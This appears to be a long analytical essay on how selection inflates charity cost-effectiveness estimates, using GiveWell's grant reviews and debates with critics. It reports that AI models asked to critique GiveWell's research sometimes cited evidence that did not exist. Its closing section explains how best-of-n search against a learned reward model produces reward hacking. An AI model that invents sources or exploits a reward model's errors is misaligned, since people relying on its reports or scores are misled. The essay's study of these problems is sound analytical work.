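The data for this kind of analysis had existed for years, but GiveWell had lacked the staff time to do it. It used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, for part of the work and checked the output closely. The findings informed its next grant for nets in the DRC, the largest it has made. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* says the $276 million will pay for 92 million nets and avert roughly 67,000 deaths. This estimate assumes that half of the nets would not otherwise reach anyone, which cannot be tested by comparing children born before and after a campaign. If the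 true share were a quarter, the estimate would halve.

### Who caused the improvement in Tanzania

Results for Development helped Tanzania's government supply amoxicillin, an antibiotic for childhood pneumonia, to its health facilities. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. The charity had forecast 77%, according to GiveWell's *Results for Development — Childhood Pneumonia Treatment Program*.

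GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) puts the program at 9 times the benchmark, up from 5, but with a middle 50% range of 2 to 13. GiveWell concludes only that the grants were plausibly as good as it had expected. The government already wanted to improve the supply, so it might have done so without the charity. To estimate what would have happened in that case, GiveWell looked at medicines the program did not target. The next table uses its survey figures from the period when it tracked most of these medicines. The last column subtracts each medicine's change from amoxicillin's.

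| Medicine | In stock, May 2020 | In stock, March 2022 | Change, in points | Implied effect of the program, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | 80% | 90% | +10 | |
| Zinc and rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 | +20 |
| Benzylpenicillin | 84% | 90% | +6 | +4 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 | −4 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 | −27 |

The program looks helpful or harmful depending on which medicine amoxicillin is compared with. GiveWell offers some reasons to prefer zinc and rehydration salts, which had lost the same outside funding in 2016, but admits that it did not choose a comparison in advance and that this one is unusually favorable. The table also omits the years before 2020, when the supply of amoxicillin rose fastest. Only two of the medicines outside the amoxicillin family have data from that time, and one of them was already in nearly every facility.

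A Tanzanian official did give GiveWell a specific account of how the charity had helped. The ministry had forecast demand from past use, which made demand look low whenever the drug had run out. The charity added data on population and disease, and the forecast rose by 35%.

Even basic facts about such programs can be uncertain. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five programs that advise governments and found that the charities' figures disagreed with official ones in two of the three cases where it could compare them. In surveys commissioned by Evidence Action, the share of Indian schoolchildren taking iron supplements rose by 34 percentage points, but in government data it rose by only 17.

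### How large the errors were

The logarithms of the six ratios have a standard deviation of 0.44, so a first estimate was typically off by a factor of about 2.8. This standard deviation is between the 0.25 assumed for the planner's well-studied projects and the 0.75 assumed for the speculative ones. It is also close to the 0.43 implied by GiveWell's stated range for its Ugandan net campaign, which suggests that GiveWell's researchers have a reasonable idea of how uncertain they are.

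The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.91, so there is no clear sign that GiveWell's first estimates were too high overall. But with only six cases, the 95% range for that mean runs from about 0.3 to 2.6.

We can also weight the grants by size, multiplying the money GiveWell granted or the charities spent by the estimated cost-effectiveness. Leaving out the nets, the first estimates give a total equal to the good done by $880 million spent at the benchmark. The later estimates give about $800 million, or 9% less. The totals are this close only because of New Incentives. By the later estimates, the other four grants achieved 55% of what GiveWell had expected.

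GiveWell's first estimates already included reductions for weak evidence, so they resemble adjusted values more than raw ones. If those reductions were correct, the later totals should match the first ones on average, and these results are consistent with that. A planner whose raw estimates had errors of the same size would still need to discount them. Given their prior, the planner would adjust a raw estimate of 10 to about 5.

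### Whether the highest estimates fell furthest

Helen Keller's program had the highest first estimate and the largest fall. The five grants with multiples changed order considerably:

| Grant | First estimate | Rank | Later estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller | 24 | 1 | about 5 | 4 |
| New Incentives | 11 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| Dispensers | 7 | 3 | about 2 | 5 |
| Fortify Health | 5 | 4= | about 10 | 2 |
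| Tanzania | 5 | 4= | 9 | 3 |

The later figures for Helen Keller and the dispensers are the first estimates multiplied by the ratios given earlier. Across the five grants, the correlation between the logarithms of the first estimate and the ratio is −0.63. One would expect a negative correlation if selection had favored overestimates, but this one comes entirely from Helen Keller, and the correlation among the other four grants is almost exactly zero.

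GiveWell estimated the dispensers' cost-effectiveness separately for each country, which gives a little more evidence. In the 2025 review, the estimate for Kenya stayed at 4 times the benchmark, Uganda's fell from between 6 and 7 to 5, and Malawi's fell from between 8 and 9 to 5. The highest estimate fell the most, and the differences between countries almost disappeared. Evidence Action has since decided to end its dispenser program in Malawi, where it now estimates a cost of $1,061 per DALY averted, compared with $618 in the parts of Uganda where it will keep its dispensers.

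GiveWell now estimates the value of vitamin A programs state by state, which lets it choose the best states but also makes it choose among a larger number of noisy estimates. Its review of Helen Keller Intl lists the optimizer's curse in selecting states as something to investigate.

GiveWell's newest vitamin A grant may be a test of this. GiveWell has become more skeptical of the treatment, and now assumes it reduces child deaths by 1% to 11% in the places it models, compared with 19% in the original trials. Yet it puts the new grant at 25 times the benchmark, slightly above the 24 that proved far too high in Nigeria, because it has directed the money to places where the need seems greatest. The new figure rests on better data, but a later check will probably lower it by more than it would lower the estimate for a state picked at random.

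### When the later figure also comes from a model

GiveWell used a model to estimate that New Incentives averted 7,900 deaths. The model combined counts of the children enrolled and the money spent with GiveWell's assumptions about how much the payments raise vaccination rates and how many deaths the vaccines prevent. An error in an assumption that both models share changes both results by the same proportion, so it does not show up in their ratio.

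The speculative estimate described earlier had four independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2.4, which gave it a typical error of a factor of 5.6. If a review replaces one of these inputs with its true value, the estimate will typically change by a factor of 2.4. The other three inputs still have a combined log10 standard deviation of √3 × 0.375 = 0.65, so the revised estimate will still typically be off by a factor of 4.5. A planner who took the change of 2.4 as the size of the original error would be far too confident in the estimate.

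Several of GiveWell's least certain inputs went unchecked in this way:

- For New Incentives, it has no new trial of how the payments affect vaccination at the program's present scale. Its uncertainty about how well the vaccines work is enough to move the estimate for Bauchi, one Nigerian state, between 16 and 24 times the benchmark.
- For the dispensers, it thinks chlorinated water reduces child deaths by about 6%, with a middle 50% range of 3% to 10%. The review did not test this.
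- For Tanzania, it did not revisit the share of child deaths due to lung infections or how often amoxicillin prevents them.

New data can also be hard to interpret. The Nigerian survey measured vitamin A deficiency in two ways and got very different results. GiveWell's national estimate for the program is 9 times the benchmark under its interpretation of the survey, but would be 16 times the benchmark with the older source. Part of the drop in Helen Keller's estimated cost-effectiveness could therefore reverse.

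The review may also contain mistakes. GiveWell first reported that its $120 million in grants to New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Less than two weeks later, it found a mistake in the calculation and raised the figure to about 45,000. That correction, a factor of 1.7, is nearly as large as the change the review was meant to measure.

### Disputes without new results

Some estimates change because someone reads the same evidence differently, as in the dispute over deworming's effect on adult incomes. The evidence comes mainly from one Kenyan experiment, whose researchers surveyed participants' earnings and spending in three rounds over about a decade. GiveWell averaged the rounds and assumed the resulting gain of about 11.5% would last 40 years.

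In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness, pointed out that the measured gains shrank from one round to the next. It fitted a curve to the gains that falls by 12% a year. This reduces the total gain over 40 years by 60% and would put nearly all of the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended below its threshold at the time, which was 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

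If the gain started at GiveWell's average and fell by 12% a year, the total over 40 years would equal only about eight years of the initial gain, 80% less than if the gain had stayed constant. The Institute's estimate of the reduction is smaller because its curve passes through the higher early results and so starts at about twice GiveWell's average.

GiveWell did not dispute the calculation. According to the Institute's account of the conversation, GiveWell believed that deworming helps children learn and that better-educated adults earn more throughout their lives. It thought three imprecise rounds of data were too weak to overturn this view. Some participants were still in school during the earliest round, and GiveWell considered the spending data in the next round poor. If only the earnings from the last two rounds are counted, the decline is 10% a year and the total falls by 50%. GiveWell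 also said it had already made a large general reduction for doubts about the experiment, and that this reduction could cover this doubt too.

The Institute replied that the Kenyan data are the only direct evidence on how long the gains last, and that the effects of cash and therapy both fade in its own research. It also objected to a general reduction that could be used to answer any specific criticism, because an analyst could adjust the reduction to keep whatever answer already seemed plausible. Later that year, GiveWell publicly accepted that it should account for the decline and guessed that doing so would lower its estimates by 10% to 30%.

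The later estimate is thus between 0.4 and 0.9 times the first, depending on who makes it. The current data cannot narrow this range, because both sides agree on what the data show and disagree only about the prior for how long the gains last. Another round of surveys could narrow it.

The Happier Lives Institute's own estimates have also come down. In 2022 it estimated that StrongMinds, a charity that offers group therapy for depression in Africa, was about 9 times as cost-effective as giving cash. GiveWell examined the analysis in 2023 and estimated that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as the programs it was then funding, or between 2 and 3 times as cost-effective as cash. Later that year, the Institute reviewed more evidence and lowered its own figure to 3.7 times. Both organizations arrived at figures well below the original, which is more persuasive than a critic's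 estimate alone, though they still value happiness and income differently.

Animal Charity Evaluators once regarded leaflets about vegetarian diets as a promising way to spare animals from factory farms. It became much more doubtful in 2017 after reviewing the studies, which gave no reliable evidence that leaflets changed what people ate. A case like this is hard to add to a table of ratios, and a geometric average of the ratios leaves out the worst failures because it cannot include a zero.

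### Larger collections

A handful of charity grants is too few to measure an average fall precisely. Researchers in other fields have compared hundreds or thousands of results.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials of nudges, which are small changes such as rewording a letter to encourage people to act. It sets trials published in academic journals against all 126 trials run by two large teams that work with US governments, which covered 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who acted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points, about a sixth as much, in the government teams' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute around 70% of the gap to journals favoring striking results, a bias that is worse when trials are small. The rest reflects differences in the nudges themselves, so dividing every published effect by six would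 be a mistake.

Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020) collected results from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development program. The same kind of program often had very different effects in different places. Government-run programs had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. An estimate of a national program's effect based on a charity's pilot will therefore tend to be too high, even if the pilot's effect was measured perfectly.

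In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester compared the forecast and actual costs and benefits of 2,062 public investments, such as railways, dams and roads. Costs were usually higher than planned and benefits were often lower. Planners typically overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project.

These falls are larger than the average for GiveWell's grants. One likely reason is that GiveWell had already reduced its estimates. Another is that the people forecasting a railway's benefits often want it built, while GiveWell can give its money to something else. An average fall is easier to correct than the scatter around it, because a planner who knew that every estimate was double the true value could halve them all.

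### Which estimates anyone checks

Any record of checked estimates depends on how the cases were chosen, and people look hardest at figures that seem wrong. Both the DCP2 deworming spreadsheet and the dispenser estimate were checked because other evidence contradicted them, and both were badly wrong. Without the dispensers, the geometric mean of GiveWell's ratios rises from 0.91 to 1.1.

GiveWell reviews only some of its completed grants. It chose the first two partly because they were large or important and could inform upcoming decisions. Such grants often belong to programs that GiveWell still supports, so they are less likely to include charities that failed early. The reviewed grants could therefore look better than GiveWell's grants as a whole.

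GiveWell also reviews only what it funded, so its reviews miss good projects that it rejected. Suppose the planner funds every well-studied project with a raw estimate of at least 10. About 55% of the funded projects are really worth less than 10, and a thorough review would find them. But 27% of the projects that are worth 10 or more have estimates below 10. The planner rejects these, so they never run and no later review reveals the mistake. New Incentives could easily have been one of them, since GiveWell staff recall that its estimate was close to the threshold when they first considered it.

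Staff can check estimates for mistakes in both directions before their organization makes grants. In 2023 GiveWell asked some of its staff to look for flaws in the case for its four top charities. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that they found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell thought that fixing these could add $5 million to $40 million in grants it would not otherwise have made in 2024, and remove an amount in the same range, out of about $325 million. The staff therefore did not expect the mistakes to favor overestimates.

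Recording forecasts in advance also helps, but only if someone scores them properly. GiveWell counted 8 of its 21 forecasts about New Incentives as accurate. One that it counted as a failure gave a 50% chance that clinics would have to suspend operations on many days, which did not happen. A single outcome cannot show that a 50% forecast was wrong, because the test is whether about half of many such forecasts come true. GiveWell's reviews do not yet contain enough forecasts for that test.

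A planner could estimate the size of its own errors by spending part of its budget on studying projects picked at random from its whole list, including some it had rejected. It would need to measure results with data it hadn't used in the original estimates. With 40 projects, it would know the standard deviation of its errors to within about 11%, compared with about 30% for the six grants here.

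## Adjusting inputs, adjusting totals and gathering more evidence

A planner that knows roughly how large its errors are must still choose how to correct them. It can reduce the doubtful inputs before multiplying them together, shrink the final estimate, rank projects by a pessimistic estimate instead of an average, or cap its estimates at a maximum value. GiveWell mostly adjusts its inputs. Noah Haber, who shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for critics of its research, argued that it should rank programs by pessimistic estimates instead.

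### Adjusting the inputs

GiveWell makes these adjustments by judgment, without formal Bayesian calculations. Its researchers decide how far they trust a measured effect and multiply it by a fraction, as in these examples from December 2023:

| Program | Measured effect | Share GiveWell kept | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming | 10% higher adult income | 13% | No replication, and small effects on schooling |
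| Vitamin A | Fewer child deaths | 74% | Older trials, and a poorly understood mechanism |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | Less malaria | Nearly all | Several well-run trials that agree |

GiveWell therefore models deworming as raising income by 1.3%. It finds it easier to judge whether a 10% rise is plausible than whether a program could be 20 times as good as the benchmark. If two programs are estimated at 20 and 10 times the benchmark and the gap looks wrong, GiveWell's policy is to reconsider the inputs responsible instead of cutting the 20 to 15.

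Working on inputs also has a statistical advantage, because the total doesn't show how much of an estimate comes from the more reliable inputs. Suppose a speculative estimate is the product of two inputs that contribute equally to the spread of true values. The planner measures the first exactly, so all the error comes from the second. An estimate of 100 might then be 5 × 20 or 1 × 100. Shrinking only the rough input gives an adjusted value of 11 in the first case and 3 in the second. A planner who looked only at the total would give both projects 6.5.

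The method fails when someone forgets to adjust an input. GiveWell found that it had been averaging raw laboratory tests of whether mosquitoes resist the insecticide on bed nets. Within a single country, the share of mosquitoes killed often ranged from 0% to 100%. Based on these averages, GiveWell cut the benefit of nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria, which made a net in Nigeria look 2.1 times as effective as one in Chad. Moving both cuts halfway to their average would reduce that ratio to 1.4. GiveWell had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of fatal childhood diarrhea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. The low figure was hard to believe after an Indian trial in which the vaccine halved severe rotavirus illness. Splitting data by age, region and disease creates many noisy inputs, and a planner looking for the best place to work will tend to choose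 places that look good because of errors.

A fixed fraction also does not adjust for the size of the claim. If the deworming trial had found a 100% rise in income, keeping 13% of it would give a 13% rise, even though the trial's result would be much harder to believe. GiveWell would presumably choose a smaller fraction, but only if someone noticed that the result was implausible. No adjustment to an input can correct a model that leaves out an important benefit or harm.

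### Shrinking the total

The alternative is to enter every input at face value, calculate how uncertain the total is, and shrink the total toward a prior. A *Monte Carlo simulation* calculates the total's uncertainty by drawing each input at random from its range, multiplying the draws, and repeating this thousands of times.

Tanae Rao tried this on GiveWell's top charities in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, using ranges worked out with Sam Nolan and Hannah Rokebrand. The prior was normal, with a mean of about 3 times the benchmark and a standard deviation of about 1.5. New Incentives, the vaccination charity, fell from second to fourth.

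In a later review, GiveWell put New Incentives at 25 times the benchmark. One good result does not refute a ranking rule, but 25 is almost 15 standard deviations above the mean of Rao's prior, so such a program is practically impossible under that prior. Rao had warned that a normal prior was unsuitable and no longer endorses all of the post's arguments. The ranges also came from GiveWell's own model, which already included its skeptical fractions, so the calculation counted some doubts twice.

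Rao's post also shows the effect of measuring only part of the uncertainty. New Incentives stayed second with an eighth of the full standard deviation, fell to third with a quarter, and was already fourth with half. The measured part may also be unrepresentative. One charity might rely on a precise trial from a different setting, and another on a less precise trial from its own. If the analyst counts only the trials' published margins of error, the first charity's estimate will look more certain, even though nobody knows whether its trial applies.

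GiveWell accepts that shrinking totals could work in principle. It objects that the inputs would no longer be anyone's best guess, so a reader could not look up what GiveWell believes about deworming and income, and staff would be less likely to notice a mistake. GiveWell also has no data for some inputs, such as how much sooner a government will act because of a charity's lobbying, so its figure for such an input is already a belief and not a raw estimate that could be shrunk.

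### Ranking by a low percentile

Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022) argues that the optimizer's curse biases GiveWell toward uncertain programs, because GiveWell funds programs whose best-guess value is above its threshold. Haber proposed simulating the range of values each program might have and basing decisions on a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile, which the program has an 80% chance of exceeding. Another version of the proposal uses the probability that the program beats cash transfers.

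GiveWell agreed that it would have this problem if it used raw data, but replied that most of its inputs already reflect its skepticism. Taking the 20th percentile as well would penalize a program like deworming twice for the same weak evidence. To show how much difference this makes for the planner's projects, the third column applies Haber's rule to the raw estimates and their error ranges, and the last column applies it after the planner has combined the estimates with its prior.

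| Project | Adjusted value | 20th percentile, raw | 20th percentile, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied, estimate 10 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Speculative, estimate 100 | 6.5 | 23 | 1.8 |
| Well-studied, estimate 100 | 45 | 62 | 26 |
| Speculative, estimate 1,000 | 13 | 234 | 3.7 |

The rule is too lenient when applied to raw estimates. It divides every speculative estimate by 4.3, but the right divisor is 15 for an estimate of 100 and 75 for an estimate of 1,000. The planner would have to lower the percentile to about the 2nd before the well-studied project estimated at 10 ranked above the speculative one estimated at 100.

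The rule is too harsh when applied to adjusted values. The speculative project's adjusted value of 6.5 already reflects the chance that the project is nearly worthless, and the rule cuts it again, to 1.8. A speculative project would now need an estimate of about 1,340 to tie with the well-studied project estimated at 10, even though its expected value would then be twice as high.

A commenter on Haber's essay raised the familiar objection that errors matter less to the ranking when true values are heavy-tailed. Haber answered that the ranges in a full analysis would be heavy-tailed too, and that the proposed rules handle this because they depend on the lower tail and not on how heavy the upper one is. But much of a project's expected value can come from a heavy upper tail. Suppose one project is certainly worth 6 and another has a 15% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing.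 The second has an expected value of 15, but its 20th percentile is 0 and would still be 0 if success were worth 10,000. A funder who backed 100 independent projects of the second kind would have less than a 1% chance of doing worse than one who backed 100 of the first.

The 20th percentile also doesn't reflect bad outcomes whose combined probability is below 20%, so a funder who wants to avoid disasters needs a separate rule for them. For example, a project with an 85% chance of being worth 10 and a 15% chance of being worth −100 has a 20th percentile of 10 and passes easily, although its expected value is −6.5.

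GiveWell estimated the value of a Ugandan bed-net campaign at 18, with quartiles of 7 and 27. If the range is roughly log-normal, the 20th percentile is about 6. GiveWell's threshold in 2022 was 10, so the campaign would pass on its best guess but fail on Haber's rule unless the threshold were lowered too. The estimate of 18 already included a one-third reduction for the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets.

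### Capping or dropping extreme figures

GiveWell also places ceilings on some inputs. A pooled analysis of 15 trials found that safe water reduces deaths among young children by 30%, which GiveWell and the experts it consulted thought was surprisingly high. GiveWell therefore calculated the largest effect it considered plausible by multiplying the reduction in diarrhea by the share of child deaths due to infectious diseases of any kind. If chlorine prevents 25% of diarrhea and infections cause 65% of child deaths, the ceiling is 25% × 65%, or about 16%.

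GiveWell estimated from the trials that chlorine dispensers in Kenya reduce deaths by 6.1%, but it used the ceiling of 5.6% instead, according to *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. If the ceiling is right, 5.6% is still too high, because an effect that cannot exceed 5.6% must have an expected value below that. If every effect from zero to the ceiling were equally likely before the trials, and the trial estimate had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the expected effect would be 3.6%.

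Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who shared first prize with Haber, averaged the two kinds of evidence instead. They estimated an effect of 8% from deaths in the trials and 3.5% from diarrhea. Weighting each estimate by its precision put three quarters of the weight on diarrhea and gave 4.6%, while equal weights would have given 5.75%. According to the post, averaging is better in principle than a ceiling, but three quarters may be too much weight for the indirect evidence. It also notes that the two estimates are not independent, because some trials supply data on both deaths and diarrhea.

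A GiveWell researcher replied in the comments that the ceilings no longer affected GiveWell's results, because its newer estimates of the effect were below them. The competing figures for Kenya range from 4.6% to 6.1%, a factor of only 1.3. The shortfall in dispenser users was a factor of about 3, and none of these methods would have revealed it.

A ceiling on the total is cruder than a ceiling on an input. If the planner counted every estimate above 20 as 20, it would treat the well-studied project and the speculative project as equals when both are estimated at 100, although their adjusted values are 45 and 6.5. Dropping all estimates above 20 would exclude both projects. Even if 5% of well-studied estimates contain gross errors, a well-studied project estimated at 100 is worth 9.2 after adjustment, more than one estimated at 10. Dropping makes more sense at 1,000, where the estimate almost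 certainly contains a gross error, but only if nobody can check it.

GiveWell's funding threshold works a little like a ceiling. GiveWell explained in September 2026 that it uses its estimates mainly to decide whether a program passes the threshold, rather than to rank the programs above it. This is reasonable for a funder that can support every program that passes, but a planner with one grant still has to choose among them.

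### What GiveWell has changed since

In its 2023 reply, GiveWell admitted that it cannot tell whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it never observes the true effect of deworming on incomes. The 87% reduction could be too large or too small. GiveWell also could not prove that Haber's rule would do worse.

GiveWell kept ranking programs by its best guesses, but promised to publish quartiles for important inputs and, for some programs, for the total. It began with tests that change one input at a time and was slower to add ranges for totals, though its review of the Tanzanian pneumonia program includes such a range. Testing single inputs understates the overall uncertainty but helps show where more research would be useful. In the Ugandan model, the best guess for the rate at which young children die of malaria is 0.6%, with quartiles of 0.3% and 0.9%. Because the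 model multiplies its inputs, changing this rate alone to either quartile would move the estimate from 18 to about 9 or 27, nearly the whole range that GiveWell gave for the total.

GiveWell has put more effort into gathering evidence from outside its models, including reviews of past grants. In May 2026 it wrote that most of its important modeling insights about malaria had come from new perspectives rather than from refining particular inputs. It planned to spend the year seeking outside views.

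### Several estimates of the same project

Discounting takes the evidence as fixed, but a planner can often get more. Suppose it commissions several estimates of one speculative project, all with the usual typical error of a factor of 5.6, and every one comes out at 100. If the errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of k estimates divides the error variance by k, from 0.5625 to 0.5625/k, and the usual formula applies:

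| Number of estimates, all 100 | Independent errors | Three quarters of error variance shared | All error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 48 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

The shrinkage factor rises from 0.31 to 0.47 with two independent estimates and to 0.64 with four. Two are enough to move the speculative project well ahead of the well-studied one, which is at 7.2. But if three quarters of the error variance comes from a source all the analysts share, such as one doubtful trial, no number of estimates would raise the speculative project's adjusted value above 8.4. Ten runs of one AI model on the same documents are probably closer to the right-hand columns than to the independent one.

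Karnofsky made the same point with his normal model in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published in 2011. His prior again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate of X has an error standard deviation of X. K independent estimates that agree have a combined error of X/√K, so

adjusted value = KX/(K + X²).

The adjusted value peaks at √K/2, when X equals √K. Its maximum is therefore 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four and 5 with a hundred. When X is much smaller than √K, the adjusted value is close to X, so a planner should look for higher estimates. When X is much larger, the adjusted value is close to K/X, and only more evidence helps.

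Toby Ord, a philosopher, doubted in the comments that errors grow as fast as the estimate X, and suggested errors of X/2 or √X instead. Karnofsky replied that X/2 leaves the pattern unchanged. In his formula, halving the errors has the same effect as having four times as many estimates. The square root does change the pattern, because the adjusted value becomes KX/(K + X), where K is the number of independent estimates, and this keeps rising with X instead of eventually falling. But it cannot exceed K, so Karnofsky's practical advice still holds: when estimates are very rough, the amount of independent evidence limits how good a project can reasonably look.

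To get that evidence, Karnofsky recommended looking for parts of a charity's account that could turn out to be false and checking them, as an investigative journalist would. He recommended this over building more cost-effectiveness models because those tend to use the same data and simplifications. Each check that the charity passes reduces the uncertainty, though by less than a fully independent estimate would.

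### When another estimate is worth paying for

Every new estimate in the table is 100, which is unlikely. A high first estimate is mostly error, and a second, independent estimate will usually reveal this. After a first estimate of 100, the planner should expect the second to be around 4, with only about a 5% chance of it reaching 100.

The second estimate can still be worth buying. There is a 33% chance that it comes out above about 10, in which case the speculative project's adjusted value passes 7.2 and the planner should switch to it. Otherwise, the planner funds the well-studied project as before. Averaged over all possible results, the expected value of the chosen project rises from 7.2 to about 8.2, a gain of 13%. Economists call this gain the *value of information*. The planner could spend up to about 12% of its budget on the second estimate and still do better than it would without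 it. If the second estimate shared three quarters of its error variance with the first, the gain would fall to about 4%.

A planner choosing where to give gains nothing from information that cannot change its decision. If the rival were a well-studied project estimated at 100, the second speculative estimate would have to exceed about 25,000 to change that decision. The planner should therefore investigate projects that are close to being chosen, especially those with large uncertainty.

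The size of later grants matters too. Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, gives an example of how GiveWell decides whether to pay for a trial. The trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of showing that a program is 11 times as good as cash, when GiveWell's money would otherwise go to programs at 10 times. A good result would lead GiveWell to spend $10 million a year on the program for ten years. The expected gain, before any discounting for time, is

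30% × $10 million × 10 × (11 − 10) = $30 million

in benefits valued as cash. Spending the $2 million directly on programs at 10 times would yield $20 million, so the trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. A tenth more benefit per dollar can justify an expensive trial because it applies to $100 million of later spending. A planner making a single $5 million grant could not justify the same trial. The planner also has to shrink the trial's result before acting on it, or some of the 11s will be new overestimates.

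GiveWell spends around $10 million a year on new randomized trials. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) reports that some of these trials affected tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants. In 2025, GiveWell made 18 grants, totaling about $39 million, mainly to inform future decisions, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*.

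Several of these grants are first stages that may lead to larger grants. In Bauchi, Nigeria, GiveWell funded a large trial of delivering rehydration salts door to door for children with diarrhea. Early results suggest that 3,000 distributors reached about 80% of households with young children and that more families used the salts. GiveWell is considering whether to expand the program. It also gave the charity GiveDirectly a small grant to look for better ways of giving cash, then funded pilots of three of them.

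Staging limits the loss from an overestimate, because the planner commits most of the money only after seeing new evidence. Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulated a funder choosing programs over many periods. Planning when to re-evaluate a program achieved much more than relying on a single study. But staging takes time, and a pilot may not represent the full program. For example, a charity can supervise a small pilot more closely than a national campaign.

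A planner could also spread its research money thinly across many projects, as with many small A/B tests. By the calculations here, it is better to gather more evidence on a few leading candidates, provided the new evidence doesn't share the errors in the original estimates.

### Independent surveys and AI critics

After a separate study cast doubt on the dispenser program's routine surveys, GiveWell paid an outside group to use the charity's own survey procedure in the same places. This helped show that field staff had departed from the procedure.

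Outside surveyors make mistakes too. GiveWell reported in August 2026 that its researchers had followed surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria who worked long days under time pressure and were liable to skip households that were hard to reach. Programs are also more likely to miss those households, so skipping them makes coverage look better than it is. GiveWell now asks for GPS tracking and return visits to a random sample of homes. In Burkina Faso it is paying for dried-blood tests to find out whether children take the second and third doses of malaria medicine at home. Parents' reports and blood tests can both be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

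Comparing different kinds of evidence can also expose an error in an input that looks authoritative. GiveWell reported that it considered a program in an area where a statistical model estimated a heavy burden of vaccine-preventable disease, but good recent surveys showed that most children there were already vaccinated. GiveWell concluded that the modeled burden was probably too high and did not fund the program. In its 2023 reply to Haber, GiveWell had counted modeled disease figures among the inputs that needed less adjustment, because the modelers had already applied Bayesian methods.

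AI models can provide a second review of research with less staff time. In 2025 GiveWell had models propose 20 to 30 criticisms of its research on each of six kinds of program, discard those GiveWell had already addressed, and keep the 15 that seemed most important. About 15% of the criticisms were useful, or roughly two per report, for 75 minutes of staff time. By that December, GiveWell had the informal impression that the share had risen to around 30%.

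One useful criticism was that programs for malnourished children select them when they are at their lightest, then weigh them again on discharge. Because weight fluctuates and scales are imperfect, some of the children would have weighed more the second time even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit. Other criticisms cited evidence that did not exist, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, though the concern that the focus groups supposedly supported was plausible. The models helped most on subjects GiveWell had studied least, and rarely produced anything new about bed nets.

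By August 2026, GiveWell had trained an AI model that, with human oversight, catches spreadsheet errors that staff used to look for by hand. GiveWell had less success using AI to criticize its reasoning. Catching spreadsheet errors may be more valuable to a planner worried about gross errors.

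## AI planners that search for high estimates

An AI planner can write its own plans instead of choosing from a list of projects that someone else drew up. It can score them with a *learned model*, a program trained on past examples to predict how good a plan is. This lets it compare thousands of candidates, far more than the dozens a charity evaluator compares. Because one model produces all the scores, it makes similar mistakes on similar plans. If the planner keeps revising its plans to raise their scores, it will drift toward the kinds of plan that the model overrates.

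### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to search is to generate n candidates, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Developers of language models use this method, called *best-of-n*, to choose among several answers to the same question. The scores come from a *reward model*, usually trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The next table applies best-of-n to plans like the well-studied projects, first without gross errors and then with the 5% rate assumed earlier.

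| Candidates (n) | Winner's average true value, no gross errors | The same, with 5% gross errors | Chance that the winning estimate has a gross error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 30 | 11 | 8.1 | 36% |
| 100 | 17 | 7.3 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 34 | 3.5 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 64 | 4.4 | over 99.9% |

When estimates can contain gross errors, considering more candidates helps only up to a few dozen. Beyond that, the chosen plan tends to get worse, because the highest estimate usually belongs to an ordinary plan with a large error. A planner that knew the error rates could avoid this decline by ranking plans by adjusted value. Among 1,000 candidates, it would choose one with an estimate near 43, worth about 14.

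Language models show the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew. When scores keep rising while the answers get worse, researchers call it *reward hacking*, or overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is large.

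The table probably overstates how well a planner with a learned model would do, because it assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Suppose the model overrates every plan that relies on a government adopting the program nationwide. The top 20 candidates may then all be plans of this kind, so choosing the second or third instead of the first would not avoid the error. Revising the leading plans makes the problem worse. If 5% of the first batch relied on nationwide adoption, most of the next batch might, because the planner built it from the highest-rated plans in the first.

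### Overestimation in reinforcement learning

Researchers ran into this problem much earlier in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a high reward. A standard method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. It uses the highest of its current estimates as the value of that next action, so the optimizer's curse affects every step.

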